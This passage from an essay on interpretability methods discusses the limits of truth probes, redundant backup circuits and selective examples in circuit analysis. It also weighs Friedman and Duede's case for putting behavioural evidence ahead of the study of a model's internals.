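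For example, Friedman and Duede recount how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for truth on affirmative statements, and how Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the probes failed on negated ones. A probe that had learned familiar pairings, such as Paris and France, would correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but might also accept "Paris is not in France". Later probes overcame many of these problems, though researchers still disagree about what they detect.

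Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) found. Suppose a network has two components that each compute the whole answer. If researchers remove either one, the network still works, so the remaining one looks like a complete explanation and they could conclude that the network doesn't use the one they removed. They would have to remove both to see that the network needs at least one. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied for each arithmetic operation form more than five million pairs to test, and a backup might involve more than two neurons.

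For a related reason, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* warns against speaking of a single, self-contained mechanism where researchers find many interacting ones. The published explanations are also not a fair sample of a model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

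### Should behaviour have the last word?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should begin by studying a model's behaviour across many contexts, then use it to guide and check their study of the model's internals. They mainly target claims that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, but the argument also applies to claims about capability.

Activity inside a model can correlate with a label for more than one reason. A probe that seems to detect truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, because the two mostly coincide in its training examples. Even a reliable truth probe couldn't show that a model believes a statement rather than accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept a client's story during a trial. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does, because belief should respond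 to the evidence and acceptance to the stakes.

Friedman and Duede also use an example from neuroscience that Krakauer and colleagues used in 2017. Some fish find objects in the dark with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied their responses to signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that prey produce much more localised signals. By testing with localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

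The argument is convincing about interpretation. No one can identify a list of numbers as a representation of truth, or of a sum, without connecting it to what the model does. People who study internals largely accept this. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect of an intervention on the model's output as the most important check on their explanations.

Friedman and Duede's view that most of the evidence should come from behaviour is harder to accept. The *Clock* and *Pizza* networks give the same answer to every possible sum, so no set of sums could tell them apart by their answers. Varied contexts also help only if they include the informative ones. A bank that tested Quirke and Barez's network on random five-digit sums would need more than 20,000, on average, to find one carry chain as long as the one in 44,445 + 55,555. If the bank knew that the network handled the digits in parallel,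 it could try that sum first, but it would still have to run the sum because the explanation might be wrong.
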